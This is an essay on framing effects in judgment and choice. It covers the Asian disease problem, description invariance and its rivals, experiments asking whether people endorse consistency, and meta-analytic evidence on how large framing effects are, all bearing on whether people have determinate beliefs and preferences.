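# Framing effects and whether people have determinate beliefs and preferences

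## What is a framing effect, and why might it show that people lack settled beliefs and preferences?

A framing effect occurs when people judge or choose differently because the same facts are presented to them differently. Psychologists introduced the term to the study of decisions around 1980, and economists, political scientists and philosophers later adopted it. Framing effects matter in practice because doctors, pollsters and governments all have to choose some wording. They also matter to the study of minds, because if the wording of a question can decide a person's answer, perhaps that person had no definite belief or preference to report.

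The standard example is the Asian disease problem, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman presented in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. Two groups read that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, that experts expected it to kill 600 people, and that there were two programmes to choose from. The two groups' questionnaires differed only in how they described the programmes.

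| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

With 600 lives at stake, saving 200 and losing 400 are the same outcome, and the two gambles are also equivalent. The gamble saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so it has the same expected result as the sure option. Yet most people who read about lives saved chose the sure option, while most who read about lives lost chose the gamble. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) reports an even wider gap for an earlier version with slightly different wording. In that version, 76% of 158 people chose the sure option when they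 read about lives saved, compared with 13% of 169 when they read about lives lost.

Each student saw only one version, so nobody in the 1981 experiment contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 people in every hundred (72 minus 22) would have taken the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reported that the effect survives when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. The conflict puzzled these respondents, and after rereading they still wanted the sure option in the first version, the gamble in the second, and consistency between the two. The paper gave no count of these people. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues gave the same participants a slightly modified version of both problems. The sure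 option was chosen by 71% in the first and 55% in the second, and about 20% of individuals showed the effect, far fewer than the 1981 figures suggest.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with their prospect theory. People measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for a little less as the total moves away from that point. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the reference point is 600 dead. Saving 200 is then a gain worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so the sure option looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the reference point is nobody dead. Losing 400 is then more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better. The theory also has people give moderate probabilities less than their full weight, which strengthens both preferences. On this account, the way value flattens out on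 either side of the reference point is stable, but the reference point depends on the wording, so people may lack a stable preference between the two programmes.

### Kinds of framing

The Asian disease problem shows an equivalence framing effect, which is a change in judgment or choice caused by swapping one description for another that must be true whenever the first is. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates this from emphasis framing, in which a speaker draws attention to some considerations at the expense of others. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one treating it as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Those who watched the free speech story were more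 tolerant of the Klan. This result is no great threat to the idea of settled preferences, because free speech and public order are different considerations, and a person with perfectly stable values might answer differently after being reminded of one of them. In the Asian disease problem, it is much harder to find an extra consideration in "400 people will die" for someone who already knows that 200 out of 600 will live.

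Survey questions often fall between the two. In *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?* (2003), the political scientist Bartels cites American surveys from 1984 to 1986 in which 20 to 25% of respondents thought the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65% thought it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels thinks it is hair-splitting to look for a substantive difference between the two. Druckman is more careful, and counts a wording effect as an equivalence effect only where someone has established that the wordings are equivalent. Druckman's stricter rule is safer here, because "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" could bring different programmes to mind.

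The Asian disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, a type of equivalence framing in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble, with both described in terms of gains or both in terms of losses. In attribute framing, a simpler type, the experimenter describes one feature of one thing in positive or negative terms. In an example that McKenzie and colleagues use, some participants read that 85% of patients on a new treatment survive at least five years, and others read that 15% die within five years. The first group rates the treatment more highly. Because participants aren't choosing between options, their answer is closer to a belief about how good the treatment is than to a preference. A reply that works for one kind of effect may therefore not work for the other.

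### The argument

To believe something is to take it to be true, with more or less confidence. Druckman defines a preference as a ranking over a set of objects, so someone comparing policies A and B may prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent. That list omits a fourth possibility, that the person does not rank the two at all, and much of the dispute is about this possibility.

A determinate attitude is a belief or preference whose content, direction and rough strength are settled before anyone asks about it. Someone can have a determinate preference for city life without being able to put a price on it, but it must already be settled which kind of life they prefer and whether they prefer it by a little or a lot.

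The argument from framing effects to the lack of such attitudes is short:

1. If a person has a determinate preference between two options, that person will choose the same option under any two equivalent descriptions of them.
2. Many people choose differently under equivalent descriptions.
3. So those people had no determinate preference between those options.

The version for beliefs replaces "preference" with "belief" and "choose" with "judge". Bartels nearly states the argument's first step when he writes that any reasonable choice of language would elicit definite, preexisting preferences equally well. His example is a 1997 referendum in Houston. The city council asked residents whether they wished to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and they voted no by 55% to 45%. Polls had indicated that they would approve a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment",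 which would have had the same legal effect. If the argument is sound, it may be a mistake to ask which wording captured what Houston's voters really wanted.

Much policy advice relies on a similar idea. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that because people's preferences are often "unclear and ill-formed", defaults and wordings will inevitably influence their choices. They conclude that some form of paternalism is unavoidable, and that planners might as well steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

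### Irrational, constructed, indeterminate

People draw at least three conclusions from framing experiments and often confuse them. The first is that people are irrational, because their choices violate description invariance, the rule that a reasonable person should make the same choice when the same options are described in equivalent ways. The second is that preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, from whatever values and cues are available. The third is that preferences are indeterminate, meaning that before the question was asked, there was no fact about which option the person preferred. Only the third is the conclusion of the numbered argument.

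Irrationality can occur without the other two, as an example from Tversky and Kahneman's article shows. They offered 86 people a choice between two gambles. One was a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The other was a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose, and all 86 chose it. Another 150 people faced two decisions together, whose options could be combined into either gamble. In one they could take a sure $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which add up to the worse gamble, and only 3% chose the combination that adds up to the better one. The people who chose the worse gamble surely had a settled preference for losing $750 over losing $760, but failed to do the sum.

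People can construct a preference on the spot without being irrational, and even when what they would prefer is already settled. Imagine a woman who cares about a short commute far more than about anything else in a home. An agent tells her about two flats she has never heard of. She has no stored ranking of them, so she has to form one. But her values allow only one answer, and she would reach it however the agent described the flats, so which one she would prefer was settled before the agent called.

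Suppose instead that she has known both flats for months. One is near her sister and the other is by the sea. Neither seems better to her, but they are not exactly equal, since a small cut in the rent of one would not settle her choice. She is told that she must sign today, and she signs for the flat by the sea. There was no fact about which flat she preferred. She still has no preference after signing, so she did not construct one by choosing, and she broke no rule.

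Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such results. Tversky and Kahneman present theirs as violations of the consistency and coherence that rational choice requires. Bartels concludes that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences", and adds that the attitudes are not irrational in any ordinary sense. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concludes that people often construct their preferences in answering, and asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of eliciting them produce different orderings. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that they are nothing until he calls them. The last umpire's answer merges the claim that a preference is settled only when someone asks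 for it with the claim that nothing existed before then. The woman with the commute settles her preference only when the agent rings, but some of it existed already.

Tversky and Kahneman prefer to compare framing to viewing two mountains. Which one looks taller may change as the viewer moves, but which one is taller does not, and they hold that a rational person's preference should likewise stay the same when the frame changes. If preferences are like the heights of mountains, which a surveyor can measure, a framing effect is an error in measuring something real. In *Framing*, a philosopher's review of the field, Grüne-Yanoff (2016) observes that when seemingly irrelevant changes of wording shift a person's preferences, we become less certain what that person prefers. This is hard to deny, but the person may have a settled preference that we haven't identified or may have none, and the experiments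 alone don't establish which.

### Where a critic can resist

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is true only if the descriptions are equivalent as listeners understand them, as well as formally. A critic may say that listeners read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", or that they infer extra information from a speaker's choice of words. It is also an empirical question how many individuals reverse their choices, how reliably they do so, and on what sorts of problem.

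If the gambles above are a fair guide, the first premise is false as it stands, because people can have a determinate preference and still choose against it when they fail to see that two problems are the same. Defenders of the premise can add that the person must recognise the equivalence. They then have to account for people who recognise it and still give two answers. They also have to say how much consistency a preference requires, since we usually say that people prefer one thing to another even though nobody's behaviour is perfectly consistent.

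One can also accept that people lack settled beliefs and preferences without seeing this as a failing. McKenzie and colleagues hold that a rational person may leave some pairs of options unranked. Such a person could choose one option under one wording and the other under a different wording without making a mistake.

At most, framing effects show that the people who would switch lack settled preferences between the options they would switch between, and hardly anyone has thought beforehand about choosing between two epidemic programmes. Bartels believes that the problem extends to subjects people know well, and cites a 1997 survey on abortion. Half the respondents rated their feelings towards "opponents of abortion" and "supporters of abortion", and the other half rated "pro-life people" and "pro-choice people". Respondents rated both camps more warmly under the names the camps had chosen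 for themselves. These labels carry associations that a swap of "85% survive" for "15% die" does not, so the result is weaker evidence of unsettled attitudes than the Asian disease problem, though unsettled attitudes would be more surprising on abortion.

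## Why should equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice?

Tversky and Kahneman give the standard statement of description invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986): "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". This is a rule about how people ought to choose, while the first premise of the argument above is about how people with settled preferences do choose. The rule matters to the premise because, if there can be a good reason to choose differently under equivalent descriptions, someone with perfectly settled preferences might have that reason and act on it.

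Tversky and Kahneman defend the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice partly by comparing it with other rules. Decision theorists usually hold that a rational person maximises expected utility, which means they weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Decision theorists derive this from simpler principles, and Tversky and Kahneman rank four of these by how hard they are to reject.

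The weakest principle is cancellation, under which people should ignore any circumstance where their options turn out the same. Someone who prefers prize A to prize B should also prefer winning A if it rains tomorrow to winning B if it rains tomorrow, since both bets pay nothing if it stays dry. Many theorists gave up cancellation after the economist Maurice Allais and the decision analyst Daniel Ellsberg produced counterexamples. Transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, has fewer critics, though some theorists drop it to account for regret. Tversky and Kahneman find dominance more compelling than either. Under dominance, people should choose an option that is better in at least one circumstance and at least as good in all the others.

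"Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions" ranks invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice, as the most basic principle of rational choice, one that everyone accepts. Theorists seldom list it among their axioms because it is built into the way they write options down. A model that represents a gamble as a set of prizes with their probabilities leaves out the words used to describe it. The intuition behind the rule is that rewording an option without changing its outcomes gives nobody a reason to choose differently.

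The ranking matters because theorists had responded to earlier violations of cancellation or transitivity by weakening the theory of rational choice until it allowed what people did. Tversky and Kahneman argue that theorists cannot give up invariance in the same way, because a theory that allows framing effects is no longer a theory of rational choice. But a theory that rules out framing effects misdescribes how people behave. Tversky and Kahneman therefore conclude that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

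One of their experiments shows why giving up cancellation isn't enough. They asked about 80 people to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% chose the $45. The same people also faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, whichever they had chosen before the game began. Since players had only a 25% chance of getting through, the options were again a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, yet 74% chose the $30. A theory without cancellation can explain either majority, but not both if it gives the same value to the same prizes at the same probabilities.

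### What it costs to break the rule

That everyone accepts a rule is not much of an argument for it. The paired gambles described earlier are a better one, because the people who fell for them ended up worse off by any standard. These are the four options, with the share of the 150 respondents who chose each:

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
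| Gains | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Losses | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Losses | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Respondents saw both decisions before answering either, and 73% chose A and D. Combining A's sure gain of $240 with D gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose B and C. Combining C's sure loss of $750 with B gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better than A and D whether the respondent wins or loses.

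The $10 is lost in choosing A over B. B is worth $250 on average, so anyone who takes A gives up $10 to avoid B's risk, which is a 25% chance of ending $750 above the average and a 75% chance of ending $250 below it. D has exactly the same risk around an average of minus $750, which equals the sure loss. Most respondents therefore paid $10 to avoid a risk in one decision and accepted an identical risk without compensation in the other. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were very surprised to learn this, and that the pattern held in a scaled-down version with real money.

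They also produced the mistake with a single choice. In two lotteries, the colour of a marble determined the prize. The lotteries were identical except that in the better one green won $45 instead of $30 and blue lost $10 instead of $15. All 88 people offered this choice picked the better lottery. For another 124 people, the experimenters merged the colours that paid the same amount within each lottery. The better lottery now had one winning colour and two losing ones, while the worse had two winning and one losing. In this version, 58% chose the worse lottery. One participant in ten, picked at random, played for real money.

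McKenzie and colleagues reject the usual case for invariance but agree that choosing a dominated pair is an error. They think invariance depends on assuming that a person ranks every pair of options and that the wording conveys nothing relevant, while dominance requires neither assumption. But the error gives only limited support to invariance in general, because the experimenters had to set the amounts precisely to produce it, and neither choice in the paired gambles is wrong on its own.

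The Asian disease problem does not lead people to a dominated choice in this way. Suppose a health minister faces two separate epidemics, each threatening 600 people, and her options are described as lives saved in the first and lives lost in the second. Like most respondents, she takes the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. In total, she has a one-third chance of saving 800 people and a two-thirds chance of saving 200. Her chances would have been the same if she had done the reverse. Her inconsistency makes nobody worse off, so if it is a fault, it must be for some reason other than dominance.

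### Two ways to guarantee consistency

Tversky and Kahneman say that people would obey invariance if they translated every version of a problem into a single standard form, called a canonical representation, before evaluating it. Someone who added up the paired gambles first would see the $10 difference. In an experiment they cite on lung cancer treatments, 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when they read how many patients survived, and 44% did when they read how many died. If everyone had converted deaths into survivors before choosing, the two groups would have answered alike.

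People effortlessly see a white plate as round and white even at an angle in dim light, when its image on the retina is an ellipse and rather grey. Listeners soon forget whether a sentence was active or passive and remember only what it meant. Tversky and Kahneman find no comparable process that makes people treat equivalent descriptions of a choice alike. They told 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing, and 72% took the sure gain. They told another 128 people to imagine being $500 richer and then to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, and 64% gambled. Both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500.

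Business schools teach students to think in terms of total assets for this reason, as Kahneman and Tversky noted in their 1984 article. They thought the advice was easier to give than to follow, because most people can't combine all their current decisions in their heads, even in simple cases. Outside finance, it may not be clear what the standard form should be. A health official could count deaths from one disease, deaths from all diseases or deaths from any cause, and would need a reason to prefer one. A standard form also guarantees only that a person is consistent. Two officials who each stick to a different one could still disagree about every programme, and they couldn't use invariance to decide who was right.

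The other procedure is to evaluate options by their expected value, so that a 25% chance of $1,000 is worth $250. Invariance then holds automatically, because the wording doesn't change the calculation. Kahneman and Tversky see some appeal in this where lives are at stake. They reject it for money because it would forbid people to pay anything to avoid a large risk. It also can't be applied to outcomes that have no objective measure.

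Comparing expected values wouldn't guarantee the same choice in the Asian disease problem either. The programmes have equal expected results, so a person who cares only about those rates them equally under both wordings. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such a person may choose either programme under either wording without making a mistake.

### Who decides whether two problems are the same?

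Invariance applies only to descriptions of the same problem, so someone has to judge whether two descriptions qualify. Tversky and Kahneman leave that judgment to the decision maker. If a decision maker would, on reflection, regard two versions as descriptions of the same problem, the versions should lead to the same choice "even without the benefit of such reflection". In a 2000 preface, quoted by McKenzie and colleagues, Kahneman explained that this lenient rule spared researchers from having to decide what is truly equivalent. The rule also makes a charge of incoherence harder to dismiss, because people are judged by their own view of which descriptions are equivalent.

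The philosopher Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, rejects this reflection test. She reaches that conclusion by working through five versions of the principle, each after the first meant to handle a case that the previous one got wrong.

Fisher starts with a perfectly rational person who knows everything. Such a person evaluates an object the same way however it is described. They would rate Cicero's oratory the same as Tully's, because they know that both names refer to one Roman. Fisher then imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline and is unimpressed by many of Tully's legal defences, without knowing that Cicero and Tully are the same man. His ratings differ because he lacks this information, and they are not incoherent. Fisher's second version therefore makes an exception for anyone who doesn't know that two descriptions refer to the same object.

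This excuses too much. Suppose a customer in a clothes shop tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. The assistant could ask how "the yellow one" fitted or how "the Givenchy one" fitted. If she would rate the fit higher when asked the second question, she has no justification for doing so, because she has already tried the dress on and knowing the brand gives her no more information about the fit. The third version therefore adds two conditions to the exception. The person must think it possible that the descriptions refer to different things, and the difference between those things must be one that would justify different evaluations. The student meets both conditions, since he thinks Cicero and Tully are two orators with separate bodies of work, but the customer doesn't.

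The remaining changes come from an example about a basketball player. People rate him more highly when they read that he made 40% of his shots than when they read that he missed 60%. Some researchers suggest that readers take each number as a minimum. If he made at least 40%, he may have made more, but if he missed at least 60%, he can't have. On that reading, it is reasonable to rate him higher after the first description. Fisher's fourth version therefore applies to the descriptions as the person interprets them at the moment of evaluation.

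A defender of the reflection test can answer that most readers who see both sentences will agree that they describe the same performance, so by their own standards they should have rated it the same either way. Fisher replies that comparing two sentences is a different task from rating a player based on one. Seeing "made 40%" next to "missed 60%" may itself encourage people to read the numbers as exact. If so, what they say after the comparison does not settle what they reasonably understood before it. They might not notice that their reading had changed, and so could seem inconsistent even to themselves.

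Fisher admits that this is speculative, and the minimum reading can't fully support the defence. She cites experiments in her notes in which it doesn't fully explain framing effects, and DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports an effect that remains when the descriptions are fuller. McKenzie and colleagues find the reading implausible for gambles with money. It is hard to believe that people offered "a sure gain of $100" thought they might get more.

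The fifth version deals with readers who take the numbers as exact but also infer something from the speaker's wording, for instance that 40% is good by the league's standards. The player's relative standing could count as part of his performance or as part of its context. Fisher avoids deciding which by adding a second exception, for people who don't know whether the context is the same under both descriptions and think it might differ in a way that would justify different evaluations.

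The remaining principle still requires invariance, but experimenters will find it much harder to show that anyone has broken it, because they have to rule out differences in how participants understood the words and in what they inferred from them. That seems right for the basketball player but works less well for the paired gambles. The people who chose A and D did not know that their pair was equivalent to a plainly worse gamble, and Fisher designed her exceptions for people who don't know that two descriptions match. She acknowledges that the principle may need more work to deal with people who fail to infer everything that follows from their beliefs. The reflection test works in this case, because everyone who sees the totals side by side picks the better gamble. So the test seems reliable when reflection supplies a missing calculation, but not when it changes what the words mean to the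 reader.

The two formulations also differ in that Tversky and Kahneman require the same choice, while Fisher requires the same evaluation. Someone who ranks neither option above the other under either wording could satisfy Fisher's principle and still choose a different option under each.

### What people say when they see both versions

If choosers are to judge whether equivalent descriptions should lead them to the same choice, researchers need to ask them. Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many of their respondents were puzzled. Kahneman wrote in his Nobel Prize biography that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them, but he gave no figures there either.

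In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 students nine pairs of problems, keeping the two problems in each pair apart. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. In the Asian disease problem, 65% of the students had given different answers, but only 10% thought the answers should differ. They answered on a ten-point scale, so some of those differences may have been small.

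Another pair concerned a player with tennis elbow, who in one version had paid $300 to join a club. Depending on whether the fee was mentioned, 77% of the students gave different estimates of how many games the player would play in pain, and 80% held that the fee ought to make a difference. Frisch calls cases like the disease problem true framing effects, because people reject the difference in their answers once they see it, and cases like the tennis club pseudo framing effects, because people defend the difference. The two tennis problems describe different situations, so they show only that people and economists disagree about which facts matter.

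Her later results for the disease problem were less clear. McKenzie and colleagues report that in her 1993 paper, among people who showed the effect, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another thought both versions should be treated the same. The figure in the 1989 study must have been at least about 85%, because at most three of the 20 students who had given different answers defended doing so.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried to change people's minds about whether wording should matter. In one experiment, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cured 80% of people or that 20% remained sick, and a pie chart made clear that these were the same result. Some participants read an argument that the patient should ignore the wording because the objective outcome is identical. Others read that doctors tend to use negative words for results they consider poor, so the wording is worth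 paying attention to. The rest read both arguments or neither. Slightly more than half of the participants thought the patient would do well to let the wording count, and the arguments made no significant difference.

In another experiment, people rated how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of them. The experimenters then put the descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed. When they offered a chance to revise, 15% took it, mostly to make their ratings match. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to treat the two labels differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6:

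| Participants | Before reading arguments | After reading both arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave different ratings at first | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Gave the same rating at first | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |

Hearing arguments on both sides moved people slightly away from invariance, and only 2% changed their ratings of the beef afterwards. The experimenters warn that the result may depend on how they worded the arguments. But the result counts against Kahneman's claim about what people who show framing effects wish for, since the people who showed them were the least inclined to apologise for them.

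The wording of beef labels and medical results could easily be informative. The slightly modified Asian disease problem is a harder test. The argument against invariance there was that a person can look at the same problem from several reasonable perspectives. The 53% of participants who passed a rather difficult comprehension question rated how reasonable it was to answer the two framings differently, giving an average of 0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had answered differently gave an average of 1.3 and the others 0.1, and the arguments had little effect on either group. These lukewarm ratings show neither the stubborn wish for consistency that Kahneman and Tversky described nor a confident defence of inconsistency.

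Economists have found more support for other rules. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, about six rules, including dominance and transitivity but not description invariance. They presented each rule in the abstract, using diagrams of coloured circles, and asked participants whether they wanted the rule to make a choice for them or preferred to choose themselves. About 85% let a given rule choose. Only about 10% did so for rules with the opposite content, such as one that picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C, so participants weren't just agreeing to any rule they were shown.

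Participants then chose among lotteries that the experimenters had selected to provoke violations. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When shown the conflict between their rule and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer to testing invariance itself. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, presenting some of the same choices in different forms, such as a two-stage gamble and the equivalent single-stage gamble. When a student's answers conflicted, they showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in each or to choose differently. Among the 237 students who came back for another session a few weeks later, inconsistencies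 fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the number possible. The students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, but when offered the chance to revise answers that were already consistent, they did so only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent answers. Inconsistencies did not decline for one rule, which concerns whether outcomes that can no longer happen should matter.

The results differ from those of McKenzie and colleagues partly because the problems are different. Multiplication reduces a chance of a chance to a single number, and a student who sees this has found a mistake in the ordinary sense. People don't discover a comparable mistake when they learn that 85% lean beef is 15% fat.

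### What endorsement can and can't settle

Researchers who run such experiments often rely on an idea that Slovic and Tversky proposed in 1974: if a principle of choice is rational, people who understand it better will accept it more. McKenzie and colleagues doubt this, because the specialists who understand these principles best still disagree about them.

Dominance gives another reason to doubt that people's responses show whether a rule is sound. In the experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, it was the most popular rule, adopted by 90% of participants. Yet when these participants' lottery choices violated it, they corrected the choices in only 29% of cases and left the conflict unresolved in 49%. It is more likely that some of them couldn't see how dominance applied than that it is a bad rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider this kind of misunderstanding possible for all the rules that involve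 mixing gambles. Majority approval doesn't show that a principle is sound either. Most of Frisch's students thought that money already spent on a tennis club was a reason to keep playing despite pain, but economists still teach that such spending should be ignored.

Revising a choice to fit a rule isn't always a sign of endorsing the rule. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their study online with 500 people and a version of the cancellation rule, 75% adopted the rule and 25% adopted its opposite. When shown that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, participants changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases, both for the cancellation rule and for its opposite. Some of them were probably just following whatever rule was on the screen.

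These studies are better suited to the narrower question of whether particular people break a rule they accept. A shopper might insist that it was reasonable to rate the two beef labels differently, because sellers mention fat when there is a lot of it. She has not contradicted herself, so her answers are no evidence that she lacked a settled way of judging beef. The argument against determinate attitudes depends on people who agree that two versions are the same problem and still can't reconcile their answers.

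Some people do leave such conflicts unresolved, but it's hard to say what their inconsistency means. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many of the participants who did so were tired or didn't think the effort worthwhile. In a variant that charged participants $1 to decline a rule, they had more conflicts to resolve, and they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

Even a student who settles on one consistent answer may have either uncovered a preference she had all along or formed one while looking at the screen, and her final answer would be the same in both cases. Benjamin and colleagues treat a reconsidered choice as closer to what the person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors. That is a reasonable basis for giving financial advice, but it doesn't establish whether the preference existed beforehand. Frisch asks which of two conflicting answers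 reveals a person's true preference when that person agrees that the versions are equivalent, but this question has an answer only if the person already had a preference.

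## How strong is the evidence that people reverse when only the wording changes?

Psychologists have repeated the Asian disease problem often enough to show that its wording reliably shifts the choices of groups, though the effect is usually little more than half the size that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981. It is harder to find out how many individuals would change their choice, and whether readers take the two versions to mean the same thing. The argument against settled preferences depends on both, because its second premise is that many people choose differently under equivalent descriptions.

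### Size and reliability

Researchers usually compare experiments using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If about half of all participants pick each option, a d of 0.2 means that the share picking a given option differs by roughly 10 percentage points between the groups, and a d of 0.5 means roughly 24 points.

Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing experiments pooled more than 200 results. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A meta-analytic review of framing effect*, pooled studies published between 1997 and 2003. Steiger and Kühberger extended the 1998 analysis in 2018 and corrected it for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out failures. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the disease problem as part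 of the Many Labs project. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers to the same problem from an international survey about COVID-19.

| Source | Evidence on risky choices | Effect size | Approximate gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | 307 students | 1.15 | 50 points |
| Kühberger (1998) | Over 100 studies, about 30,000 people | 0.31 | 15 points |
| Piñon and Gambara | Risky-choice results from a pool of 51 studies | 0.44 | 21 points |
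| Steiger and Kühberger (2018) | The 1998 analysis, extended and corrected | 0.52 | 25 points |
| Klein and colleagues | 36 samples, 6,344 people | 0.60 | 29 points |
| Im and Chen (2022) | Over 100,000 people in 49 countries | 0.61 | 30 points |

Correcting for publication bias normally lowers an estimate, so it is odd that the corrected figure is higher than the one from 1998. The Many Labs result is easier to trust, because the teams agreed on their procedure and analysis in advance and reported every sample. Klein and colleagues collected 25 of their samples in the United States and 11 in other countries, some in laboratories and some online. They dropped the word "Asian" from the disease problem and named the participants' own country. The size of the effect varied little between samples.

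The effect doesn't depend on the details of the story either. When DeKay and three colleagues (2022) varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts at stake and the probabilities, the gap averaged about 26 points. Otterbring and colleagues (2021) replicated Tversky and Kahneman's problem with both real and hypothetical diseases.

Attribute framing seems to be weaker. Piñon and Gambara estimated its effect at d = 0.26, or about 13 points. Publication bias may account for much of the apparent effect of positive and negative wording on moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a d of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for the bias.

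Many Labs also repeated a 1941 survey experiment on a political question, where we might expect people to have firmer views. In the original, 62% of respondents asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect. However, "forbid" may suggest a harsher law than "not allow", so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that only switches from counting survivors to counting deaths.

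### A medical choice

The best-known example outside the disease problem concerns lung cancer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation.

In the survival version, 90 of 100 people who have surgery live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version gave the same results as deaths, so that 10 patients died during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18% in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising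 the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

McNeil and colleagues found that all three groups were more attracted to surgery in the survival version, and Tversky and Kahneman add that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Physicians know that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths, so the effect is unlikely to come mainly from ignorance of medicine or arithmetic. However, the physicians were choosing a treatment for a hypothetical case.

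### From groups to individuals

Most of the evidence in these experiments comes from different people reading different versions. To see what it implies about individuals, suppose each person has one fixed answer to each version of the disease problem. Some would take the sure option both times and some would gamble both times. Others would make the classic switch, taking the sure option when they read about lives saved and gambling when they read about deaths. Some people may also switch in the opposite direction.

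In 1981, 72% took the sure option in the lives-saved version and 22% took it in the deaths version. The 72% comprises people who would take it in both versions and classic switchers, who would take it only in the lives-saved version. The 22% comprises people who would take it in both versions and opposite switchers, who would take it only in the deaths version. The 50-point difference is therefore the share of classic switchers minus the share of opposite switchers, so at least 50% of people would make the classic switch. At most 72% could, since every classic switcher takes the sure option in the lives-saved version.

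| | Always sure | Classic switch | Opposite switch | Always gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest classic switchers | 22% | 50% | 0% | 28% |
| Most classic switchers | 0% | 72% | 22% | 6% |

Both rows produce exactly the published results, although half the people in the top row answer consistently and only 6% in the bottom row do. Each group had only about 150 students, so chance could have moved the 50-point gap by about 10 points in either direction. The same calculation for lung cancer implies that between 26% and 44% of people would choose surgery in the survival version and radiation in the mortality version. For a gap the size of the one in Many Labs, the minimum share who would reverse is about 29%.

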